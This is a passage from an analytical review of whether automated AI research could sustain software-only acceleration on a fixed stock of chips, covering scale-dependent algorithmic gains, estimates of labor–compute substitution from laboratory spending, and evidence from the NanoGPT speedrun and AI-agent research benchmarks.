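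This was far too little to explain the 22,000-fold gain that earlier research had estimated for 2012 to 2023. So Gundlach and colleagues trained families of models at increasing sizes and compared how quickly each family improved with compute. The LSTM (long short-term memory), an older type of network, fell further behind the transformer as the training runs grew. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The gap was about 77-fold at the size of training runs in 2017, the year the transformer appeared.

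A second scale-dependent improvement was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Two years later, the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model showed that training data should grow as fast as model size. Switching to the Chinchilla rule made almost no difference to small training runs, but the difference grew as runs got larger. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023, these two improvements account for 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues can explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

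If an algorithm's advantage grows with compute, part of what looks like algorithmic progress is growth in compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as C^0.3, where C is training compute. Training compute for notable models has been growing about 4.1-fold a year, so even if nobody invented anything, efficiency would rise by about half every year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against the transformer.

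The experiments most researchers can afford have therefore fallen in cost more slowly than the headline rates suggest. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the work as showing pretraining progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Over five years, those rates would make a frontier run about 98 times as efficient but a small run less than 8 times as efficient. The GPT-2 measure doesn't fit this pattern well, since it shows 2.5-fold progress for a model that is small by current standards. The two approaches include different kinds of improvement, and better training data probably explains some of the difference.

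Epoch AI finds the scale-dependent explanation plausible partly because the algorithms have changed so little. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, even though their designs are broadly similar. The review's other main explanation is data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text, and a small model can learn from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example of this technique, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute.

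Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, describes a study with the Princeton student Jerry Han that supports the explanation based on data. They compared public datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that the data accounted for more of the progress in pretraining than the designs did. The gains came mainly from better ways to filter text and produce synthetic text. Patel estimates that the study used between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 of GPU time, which is less than a single run of 10²³ operations would cost. Researchers can therefore learn something about data cheaply, but the best dataset in a small run may not be the best for a frontier model. Epoch AI notes that improvements in data could be scale-dependent too.

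### What this means when compute is fixed

For automated research on a fixed stock of chips, algorithmic improvements that help more at larger scales are harder to recognize in small tests, and they are less valuable if the final training run never grows.

Researchers often estimate the returns to research, r, by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs. Davidson argues that if training runs grew over the same period, part of the measured efficiency gain came from using old ideas at a larger scale, so the estimate of r is too high for a world with fixed compute.

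Davidson argues that the error is small if companies compare each model with a recent predecessor. In a hypothetical example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new algorithms seem about 3.3 times as efficient. For a fixed stock of chips, the fairer test is to use the new algorithms to train a model at the 2025 scale. The old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, so the new ones are 2.5 times as efficient by this test.

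That correction lowers the growth rate, and hence r, by about a quarter. It would leave Forethought's median of 2.4 well above the threshold of 1, but it would lower Tadepalli's central estimate from 1.07 to about 0.8, which is below the threshold. The correction is therefore small only for someone who already believes that returns are high. Its size is a guess, and Davidson asks companies to publish the data needed to determine it.

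Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, because the laboratory lacks the compute to use such good algorithms. In this case, automating research would produce a burst of progress that ended once better algorithms no longer helped with the existing compute.

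They also give a good reason to doubt that the future would look like this. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected large runs. When compute grows severalfold a year, a method that works best at next year's scale is more valuable than one that gets more from this year's. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have the opposite incentive and might find improvements that the field has neglected, as academic groups with small budgets already do to some extent. Mertens and colleagues see a weak sign of this in their data. Developers of smaller models tend to use compute more efficiently, but the relationship is not statistically significant.

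Epoch AI is less hopeful, asking why researchers haven't already found large gains of this kind if they exist. In its review, it still estimates about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain from software within a year, which is near the low end of Davidson's range of 10% to 40%.

### How far researchers can trust small runs

The remaining problem is that small experiments may not reveal which new algorithms are valuable. In Forethought's podcast, Tillman and Davidson count the transformer and the mixture of experts among the breakthroughs that help only at large scale. A researcher who can afford only tiny runs might test a similar breakthrough, see no clear advantage and abandon it.

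Measurements by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the transformer was easier to spot than that. It was already several times as efficient as the LSTM in very small runs. They trained models of several sizes, so they could also compare the slopes and see that its advantage grew with scale. Their largest runs, of around 10¹⁸ operations, would each cost about $3 by the formula for the cost of a run. A laboratory that always tests ideas at several small sizes could therefore identify many scale-dependent improvements without a near-frontier experiment.

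Most of the other changes they tested looked scale-invariant. Reverting four of a transformer's modern components barely changed how quickly it improved with compute, and the choice between two common optimizers, Adam and SGD, made a similar difference at every size. A small run is enough to evaluate changes like these. But the models had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and the conclusions about 2023 depend on extrapolating the curves by roughly five orders of magnitude. According to Epoch AI, the experiments were so small because the researchers had limited compute, so larger runs would also help researchers study whether small ones are enough.

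Kaplan's 2020 rule shows how such an extension can fail. It worked well within the range that Kaplan and colleagues had tested but got steadily worse beyond it, and by 2023 scales, correcting it was worth a factor of 3.7. Later work traced the error to small test models, omitted parameters, and a training setting that stayed constant when it should have varied with size. Kaplan and colleagues were experts who measured carefully, and it took larger experiments to expose their mistake.

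Small tests can also make ideas look better than they are. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." The laboratory has to pay for larger runs to weed these ideas out, an expense it doesn't have when a small test misses a good idea.

To test some ideas, researchers need a capable model more than a large training run. Reasoning training, in which a model learns to work through a problem before it answers, would probably have done little for GPT-2. Epoch AI cites this as a reason experiments need scale. But algorithmic progress steadily reduces the compute needed to train a model that can reason at all. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a general knowledge exam, with about the same training compute. The optimistic argument that better algorithms make experiments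 cheaper therefore seems right for experiments of this kind.

Patel cites the transformer as evidence that thinking was the scarce input. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented it in 2015, two years before it appeared. Many researchers already knew that attention, its core mechanism, could allow parallel training and pass information across long stretches of text. Patel thinks such discoveries come from persistence and from connecting existing ideas, which AI systems already excel at in mathematics.

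Lack of compute would probably not have prevented researchers from finding the transformer two years earlier. Training runs were then perhaps a seventeenth of the size, on the trend of 4.1-fold growth per year, and the transformer's advantage shows up in runs far smaller than those. The example is less convincing as a guide to how many experiments a discovery takes, because Douglas knows with hindsight which combination of ideas to try. Researchers in 2015 had many plausible combinations to choose from, and the experiments needed to find the transformer include tests of the ones that failed.

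### Two kinds of efficiency

Experiments consist largely of training, whereas an automated researcher's thinking is inference. An invention that makes one cheaper may do little for the other, so there is no reason to expect both to improve at the same rate. The forum discussion of Whitfill and Wu's paper worked out what happens when each has its own efficiency and its own diminishing returns. Write β_L for how quickly it gets harder to make researchers cheaper to run, and β_E for the same thing with experiments:

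| Elasticity | Condition for software-only acceleration |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β_L or λ > β_E |
| σ below 1 | λ > β_L and λ > β_E |

When labor and experiments are good substitutes, only one of them has to improve fast enough, because it can replace the other. When they are complements, both have to improve fast enough, because the slower one limits progress. (As before, the unlikely exception is if ideas get easier to find.) A low σ therefore doesn't rule out acceleration by itself. It does so in the original model because experiments never become more efficient there.

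A simpler version shows how much improvement is enough. Suppose that each time A doubles, the number of useful experiments rises by a factor of 2^κ. If κ is 1, experiments get the full benefit of better algorithms, and if it is 0 they get none. With σ below 1 and κ below 1, research effort eventually grows only as fast as the number of experiments, so acceleration lasts only if

κ > β ÷ λ

On Forethought's medians, κ must exceed 0.42, which means that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency must allow about a third more experiments. If r is 1.07, as Tadepalli estimates, κ must exceed 0.93 and each doubling must allow 91% more. The growth rates of 1.5-fold for small runs and 2.5-fold for frontier runs imply a κ of about 0.44, just above the first threshold and well below the second. Both rates come from years in which training runs were growing.

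If only near-frontier experiments count, and neither the chips nor the final run grows, all of this improvement has to come from x. A laboratory might, for example, trust tests a hundredth the size of a 10²⁶-operation run, at $2.8 million each. Once its algorithms were a thousand times as efficient, it would have to trust tests costing about $160,000 on Forethought's medians, or about $4,400 on Tadepalli's estimate. The larger figure seems within reach, given how much Gundlach and colleagues learned from runs costing a few dollars. The smaller one would require predicting the results of frontier runs from tests about 64,000 times smaller, and the history of Kaplan's rule suggests that extrapolating that far is risky.

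The laboratory could avoid the problem for a while by shrinking its final run as its algorithms improved. The number of near-frontier experiments would then rise in proportion to A, so κ would equal 1. But it would have to delay building a more capable model, which might also be better at research.

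## What laboratories' spending shows about compute and labor

Most of the arguments about ceilings depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and experiment compute, which nobody has measured by experiment. Economists often estimate such elasticities from how firms respond to prices. They can try this with AI laboratories because a computing operation costs far less than it did ten years ago, while researchers' pay has not fallen.

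The method assumes that a laboratory buys whatever mix of staff and compute produces its research most cheaply. Suppose wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute. If σ is 1, the laboratory uses ten times as much compute per employee, and the ratio of compute spending to wages stays the same. If σ is 2, compute per employee rises 100-fold, so compute spending grows tenfold relative to wages. If σ is 0.5, compute per employee rises only 3.2-fold and compute spending shrinks relative to wages, because cheap chips are of little use without people to plan experiments. Compute and labor are therefore substitutes if compute's share of spending rises as compute gets cheaper, and complements if its share falls.

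Whitfill and Wu turn this into a regression:

ln(E ÷ L) = σ × ln(w ÷ p) + constant

E is experiment compute, L is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of an operation. The slope of the line is σ. Each company has its own constant, so lasting productivity differences between companies do not affect the slope. Whitfill and Wu also assume that AI systems supplied none of the research labor before 2025.

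### Four laboratories, 2014 to 2024

The data cover Google's laboratory DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Each observation is one company in one year. The regressions use 27 observations, although the stated years add up to only 25.

| Quantity | Source | What Whitfill and Wu had to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | PitchBook's headcount estimates | Researchers are a constant share of all staff |
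| Wages | Financial statements of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); job postings, salary websites and news reports for the rest | Where only salaries are known, they are 40% of total pay |
| Price of compute | Epoch AI's rental rates for each company's cloud provider | Which chips each company used in each year |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's database of notable models, added up by year | A year without a major model used as much as the year before |
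| Experiment compute | One third of training compute | The ratio is the same for every company and year |

### Why the same data give two answers

Whitfill and Wu estimate that σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, when they count experiment compute directly. At that value, labor and compute would be strong substitutes, and a fixed stock of chips would not cap automated research.

They then count near-frontier experiments, which grow with the laboratory's largest training runs. The price of one such experiment is the price of an operation times the size of the experiment, so training compute, T, enters the regression:

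ln(E ÷ L) = σ × ln(w ÷ p) + (1−σ) × ln T + constant

This time they estimate σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without a matching increase in experiments. Whitfill and Wu also calculate larger standard errors for their two estimates, 0.66 and 0.42, to allow for the guesswork in the data. Even with these, the estimates are clearly on opposite sides of 1.

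A hypothetical laboratory shows how this can happen. Its wages stay the same while the price of an operation falls to a tenth of its earlier level. Its staff grows tenfold, and its experiment compute and final training runs both grow 1,000-fold. Compute per employee has therefore risen 100-fold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices, which implies a σ of 2. But a near-frontier experiment now takes 1,000 times as many operations, so the laboratory can run only as many of them as before, or a tenth as many per employee. Each one costs 100 times as much, since each operation costs a tenth of what it did. A tenfold fall in experiments per employee in response to a 100-fold price rise implies a σ of 0.5.

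Compute takes a growing share of the laboratory's spending in both calculations. If compute has become cheaper, the laboratory seems to be using it in place of people. If experiments have become more expensive, the laboratory seems to be paying more for them because it cannot use people instead.

Whitfill and Wu originally preferred the count of near-frontier experiments. In the forum version of their work, they argued that if the direct count of compute were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate. They admitted that this argument was far from conclusive, and the later paper does not choose between the two measures.

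Another weakness is that Whitfill and Wu calculate experiment compute as a third of training compute, so training compute appears on both sides of the second regression. Adding it could therefore change the estimate of σ a great deal even if the direct count were right. Because the ratio is fixed, the second estimate depends only on hiring. A σ of −0.10 means that, for a given amount of training compute, a company had very slightly more staff when wages were higher relative to compute prices. The estimate does not measure how many near-frontier experiments laboratories chose to run, since the fixed ratio makes that number constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this problem and warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong.

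They repeated both regressions with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in parentheses:

| Sample or method | Observations | σ, counting compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
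| Compute prices calculated differently | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to predict relative prices | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Something else, such as a general rise in researchers' productivity, could have raised both wages and the use of compute. The last row addresses this by using local wages for skilled workers, which affect what a laboratory has to pay but probably not how AI research works.

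Only the second column of these estimates is qualitatively similar to the main results, although Whitfill and Wu describe both columns that way. In the first column, the direct estimate is within one standard error of 1 from 2020 onwards, and below 1 with the different compute prices.

That lower figure matches a calculation from the forum discussion. Readers argued that better algorithms let each operation achieve more, so the effective price of compute fell faster than chip prices. Whitfill and Wu agreed that this would make their direct estimate wrong. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight months, repeated the regression and got 0.89. The near-frontier estimate did not change, because the efficiency gain cancels out.

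An elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.89 between compute and labor would normally imply a ceiling on research speed, but it doesn't if better algorithms also make experiments cheaper. The correction that removes the evidence for substitution between compute and labor therefore also makes that substitution less important.

### The ratio of research to training compute

The fixed ratio of one to three comes from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI gives the figures as $1 billion for research compute and $3 billion for training compute. The $1 billion was only part of the cost of research compute, because OpenAI had spread that cost over "multiple years". If it spread the cost over two years, as Epoch AI assumes, research compute cost $2 billion and the ratio was two to three.

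It is also unclear what OpenAI counted as training. One forum reader calculated that $3 billion would pay for about 50 models the size of GPT-4, which means much of the "training" was probably experimental. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that OpenAI spent about 9 times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs, while Z.ai spent about 7 times as much and MiniMax about 3 times. Whitfill and Wu's ratio assumes that spending on other R&D compute was a third of spending on final runs.

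The same reader pointed out that the method puts OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, worth about $30 million, although OpenAI had reportedly spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied that such an error does not affect σ if it is the same size every year, because the constant in the regression absorbs it. The estimate is wrong only if the error changes with relative prices. Whitfill still thought the discrepancy should reduce confidence in the results.

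The reply is correct, but compute became cheaper over most of the period, so any steady trend in the true ratio would move along with prices. The next table shows how much this could matter for the invented laboratory, whose final runs grow 1,000-fold:

| True growth of experiment compute | σ, counting compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000-fold | 2 | 0.5 |
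| 10,000-fold | 3 | 0 |

The contradiction between the two estimates could disappear if experiment compute grew more slowly than compute for final runs, and would get worse if it grew faster. Denain and Wu's figures cover only about a year at each company, which is too short to settle this. But the ratio varies between companies, which makes it harder to believe that it stayed constant within each company for a decade.

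### Wages and other reasons to buy compute

Only 13 of the wage figures come from financial statements, so about half of the wages are imputed. This is probably not the main problem, since the results are nearly the same using only data from DeepMind, which has the best wage data.

Forum readers raised the more worrying point that laboratories pay their employees mainly in equity, which had become hundreds of times more valuable since 2017. If total pay rose much faster than the data show, labor became more expensive than Whitfill and Wu think. In the invented laboratory example, an unrecorded tenfold rise in pay would bring both estimates of σ to 1.

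The sample is also effectively smaller than 27 observations. Eleven come from one company, and wages, chip prices, headcounts and training runs mostly moved in one direction for years. Many things that changed steadily over the decade could produce the same slope. With only four companies, the standard errors are also unreliable.

Laboratories also had reasons to buy compute that had nothing to do with its price. One reader listed several:

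- Anthropic obtained some of its compute through partnerships such as Amazon's $4 billion investment, perhaps not at market prices.
- After ChatGPT's release, more compute also meant more revenue.
- A laboratory might stockpile chips in order to automate research later.
- For a company that is growing very fast, the main cost of hiring may be training and managing new people, not paying them.

The reader also compared spending with rough guesses that doubling Anthropic's researchers might raise its research output by 50%, and doubling its chips by 18%. A company that minimized its costs would divide its spending in proportion to these gains. The reader thought Anthropic spent more than three times as much on research compute as on wages, which is about nine times the ratio these guesses imply. Whitfill answered with OpenAI's reported spending on salaries and research compute in 2024, which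 would reduce the mismatch to less than fourfold. Whitfill accepted the general point that hiring may cost more when a company grows faster, and that bulk discounts may make compute cheaper for larger buyers. Adding past headcount to the regression might correct for some of this.

OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 supports the objection. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute that year, roughly triple its 2025 budget, even though GPU rents rose sharply early in the year. Demand for AI and access to investors' money explain the increase better than chip prices do.

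Another reader objected that the data cover only ordinary human labor, so they don't show whether much faster or smarter researchers could make do with fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu agreed that they treat all labor as alike.

The regressions therefore barely narrow the range of plausible values for σ. Tadepalli cites them to support the possibility that experiments strongly complement labor, but that is only one of the two results. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

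### What budget shares imply

Spending data can also help to estimate the returns to research, if σ is assumed to be 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of research spending and use 67%. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. Weighting the growth of the two inputs by their shares of spending gives

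returns to research = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

where the growth rates are logarithms. If the stock of chips is fixed, only labor's third of research effort can grow, and the effective returns drop to about 0.3. Software-only acceleration requires more than 1. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.45 on compute, the same data give about 0.6, which is also too low.

Both figures depend on the assumption that better algorithms do not reduce the compute that experiments need. They also leave out research done outside OpenAI, although OpenAI's algorithms benefit from academic work. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the growth of inputs and raise the estimated returns. However, nobody has good data on how much compute academics have used.

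### How much each gain in capability must speed up research

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose a value for σ. They ask how much a small improvement in AI speeds up research now, and whether that is enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

returns to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

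They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. A model's score rises by about 4.5 points when its training compute doubles, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. With compute fixed, raising the score by one point therefore requires algorithms that are about 17% more efficient, an increase of 0.15 in the natural logarithm of efficiency. They set the returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year.

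On these figures, progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra ECI point raises research productivity by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from the older model to the newer one raised its research productivity by more than that.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. If productivity rose fourfold over 16 points, each point added about 9%.

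Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also refers to labor productivity, not research as a whole. If labor has an exponent of 0.55, as in Greenblatt's formula, fourfold labor productivity raises research effort only 2.1-fold, or about 5% per point. But the 9% per point is an average over more than a year, and the effect has probably been growing. If the whole gain had come in the last 8 points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold.

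The threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses when it includes post-training, and research effort triples, the threshold falls to about 7%. If algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues' work suggests for small training runs, the threshold rises to about 42%. Comparing 9% with 15% therefore gives weak evidence that progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

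Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the middle quantity from spending. It should equal the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, times a factor for how well a more capable model substitutes for running more copies. Older studies put this factor at 0.15 to 0.3. A laboratory would then have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that 12% of its R&D compute went to AI-driven R&D. Even if all of that compute were used for inference and compute were the only research cost, each ECI point would add only 2% to 4%.

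Passing the threshold would not guarantee lasting acceleration, since a shortage of experiments could still end it if σ is below 1.

### The data that companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that laboratories could make and reasonably share:

| What outsiders need to know | What they have now | What companies could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year | Training and post-training compute of models since 2024; efficiency at several scales |
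| Research labor | Total headcounts | Staff by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately |
| Experiment compute | Rough shares of R&D compute at a few companies | Spending by research area over time |
| Inference compute for research | Almost nothing | Spending by research area over time |
| Total R&D spending | Estimates for single years | Annual totals, with an index of what the company pays for its inputs |
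| Effect of better models on research | Staff surveys and benchmarks | Randomized trials of access to better models; results on real training problems; interviews about where AI falls short |
| Money for future research | Revenue estimates | Revenue over time, and how better models affect the cost of raising money |

They also ask for figures on training data spending. The ideal way to estimate σ would be to give research teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute and measure what they achieve. This would be expensive, though using AI systems as the labor would make it cheaper.

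The easiest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both, but we would learn little about σ from their answers. Doubling one input today has almost the same effect for any σ between 0.7 and 1. To learn more about σ, we would have to ask managers about changes far larger than any they have seen.

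## How research output changes with the experimental budget

Whitfill and Wu used regressions on company spending to study whether labor can substitute for compute, but their two models gave opposite results. A more direct test would compare researchers working on the same problem with different amounts of compute. No laboratory appears to have published such a comparison of its own staff. The closest evidence comes from a public contest, tests of AI agents, and companies that compete with a tenth of their rivals' compute.

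### A contest with cheap experiments

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Everyone uses eight H100 chips, the same text and the same target loss, and the starting point is the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. METR (2026) reviewed the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a full run now costs about 50 cents.

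METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Ideas taken straight from papers and software libraries account for a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing work for 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the contest for 1.6-fold. Most of the gain therefore came from research that others had already funded. But the contest also produced the optimizer Muon, which a contributor devised for the third record and developers later used in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models.

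Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rates all four ideas as shallow or moderate, but it rates most of the recent human ideas the same way. Nobody outside the teams knows how much compute the agents used.

In July, METR (2026) interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the 82 records set by then. Each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs in total, and one told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The six records that METR asked about in detail took about 24 hours of work each. If that held for all 25, the labor would have cost about $90,000 at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, and compute would be less than a tenth of the total cost.

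This is to be expected when an experiment costs 50 cents, because a contributor can try a hundred variations for $50. If the smallest informative test were a run of 10²² operations, costing $28,000, the whole $4,000 would pay for only a seventh of one.

METR also estimates that each 1% improvement since January 2025 has taken about 16 hours of work, and that this figure barely changed while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. That would put β in the research equation close to zero, meaning ideas were hardly getting harder to find. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. The estimate of hours is also guesswork, based on two people's memories and an AI model's reading of the code.

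The speedrun shows that people can keep finding improvements on a hobbyist's budget, including at least one that large developers adopted. It doesn't show how much faster they would have progressed with ten times the GPUs, because the record lists only ideas that worked, and people whose ideas needed more compute may never have entered. A speedrun takes at most about 10¹⁸ operations, a hundred-millionth of a 10²⁶-operation run, so some of the 77 changes may be useless in the largest training runs, and improvements that help only at larger scale could look worthless in the contest.

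The contest also helps to explain the 700-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 since 2019, which seemed too fast for such a small model. According to METR, the figure measures training time on fixed hardware, so it includes faster arithmetic and better use of each chip. Whitfill and Gundlach both find gains of only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year when they count operations alone. Gundlach's analysis, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, also uses the speedrun. These gains are close to the 1.5-fold that Gundlach's experiments with colleagues imply for small runs. Needing fewer operations and running them faster both let a laboratory do more experiments with a fixed stock of chips.

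### The same agents with more chips

AI agents make better experimental subjects than people, because the same agent can start the same task many times with different budgets. The most systematic study comes from Meta. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, ran an agent on 30 competitions from Kaggle, a data-science website, with one to eight H200 GPUs and up to 72 hours. They scored it by percentile rank, roughly the percentage of human competitors that it beat:

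| GPUs | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Using four GPUs instead of one raised the score by 13 to 16 points. Doubling again to eight made almost no difference after the first few hours. However, the standard errors are between 3 and 4 points, so the measurements could have missed a modest benefit. The smooth curve that Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted to their data implies a gain of about 4 points from the last doubling at 24 hours, where they measured 0.6. Gaining a point also gets harder near the top of the ranking, so a flat score does not prove that research progress had stopped.

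Each GPU came with its own AI worker, so labor and compute increased together, as they would if a fully automated laboratory bought more chips. Percentile ranks cannot show whether research effort doubled each time the number of GPUs did.

More surprisingly, four GPUs working in parallel matched in 3 hours the result one GPU reached in 24, using half the GPU-hours. The workers shared a pool of solutions and built on one another's best attempts, which seems to have kept the search from getting stuck. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues turned off sharing, eight GPUs scored 65.2 after 72 hours, hardly better than a single GPU whose worker could build on earlier attempts.

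Extra compute also did not help when measurements were unreliable. In one version, the agents graded their own work, and lucky splits of the data or bugs in the code could make a bad solution look excellent. That version scored 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72.

The researchers then replaced Google's Gemini 3.0 model with the newer Gemini 3.1. On eight GPUs, the newer model scored 71.7 after 3 hours, the same as the older one after 24, so better research labor had replaced seven eighths of the GPU-hours. This supports the view that labor and compute are good substitutes, although familiarity with well-known methods helps on Kaggle, and a model can have that familiarity without running any experiments.

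### More time and more money

Other studies lengthen the run instead of adding chips. *Pro² Agent* (2026) raised the time limit on 75 Kaggle tasks from 24 to 48 hours, and the share of tasks with a medal rose from 70.7% to 76.0%. That is a gain of four tasks, based on a single run at each limit.

The longest runs are in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. The company ran 18 AI models on a version of the speedrun where the goal is to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. Each agent had eight H200s and no internet access. The baseline was 3,290 steps and the human record 2,600, and progress is the share of that gap an agent closed:

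| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3, in its developer's own agent software | 22% | 46% | 5.1 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |

Fable 5 took nearly eight more days to double its first day's progress, but that first day still produced a better result than six days of GPT-5.6 Sol on the same hardware. The ranking barely changed when the models were compared after equal numbers of experiments. According to Prime Intellect, the better models repeated tests with borderline results and returned to failed ideas once the rest of the recipe had changed. The table shows best runs, and the company mostly extended runs that looked promising, so the table probably overstates the benefit of long runs.

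None of the agents found a fundamentally new method, which an earlier experiment had explicitly asked for. In that experiment, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents used about 14,000 H200-hours on roughly 10,000 training runs. They reduced the number of training steps to 2,930, compared with a human baseline of 2,990, mostly by combining and tuning published ideas. In a phase that allowed only ideas that passed a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline. At $2.50 an hour, the compute would cost $35,000, about ten times what either of METR's contributors had spent. At least for the models of spring 2026, running many experiments did not make up for a lack of original ideas.

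METR reached a similar result with agents that could each spend up to $10,000 on tokens and GPUs. The agents started from the speedrun's 78th record and had access to 32 H100s. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when retested, while Claude Opus 4.8 cut training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. For the newer models, each doubling of spending brought roughly the same additional speedup, so going from $5,000 to $10,000 helped about as much as going from $2,500 to $5,000. METR roughly estimates that people can cut training time by 1% for about $2,500, and Opus 4.8 was cheaper than people only up to about $3,300 of spending.

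Experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs, compared with less than 10% for the two human contributors. If labor and compute are complements, the agents' cheaper labor should shift spending toward experiments. But METR attributes the agents' high share to its own setup, which left the GPUs constantly available and encouraged agents to run far more experiments than they needed.

### Why these tests are not clean

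*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to changing experiment compute alone. Its agents had to improve a language model on a fixed budget that covered training and testing but not the agents' own thinking. The researchers doubled this budget from $500 to $1,000 for two agents on two benchmarks. Three of the four scores rose, two of them by less than 3 percentage points. The fourth fell by 6 points, although the agent had spent almost twice as much. Each condition was run only once, so differences of this size could be due to chance. The agents also stopped before their money ran out, so the budget probably wasn't what limited their results.

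In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each of ten agents a budget of 1,000 GPU-hours to turn a raw language model into an assistant. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 19 GPU-hours, but people rated its assistant above those of two agents that used about 1,000. Each agent was a different AI model and chose how much compute to use, so we can't infer what Gemini would have achieved by continuing.

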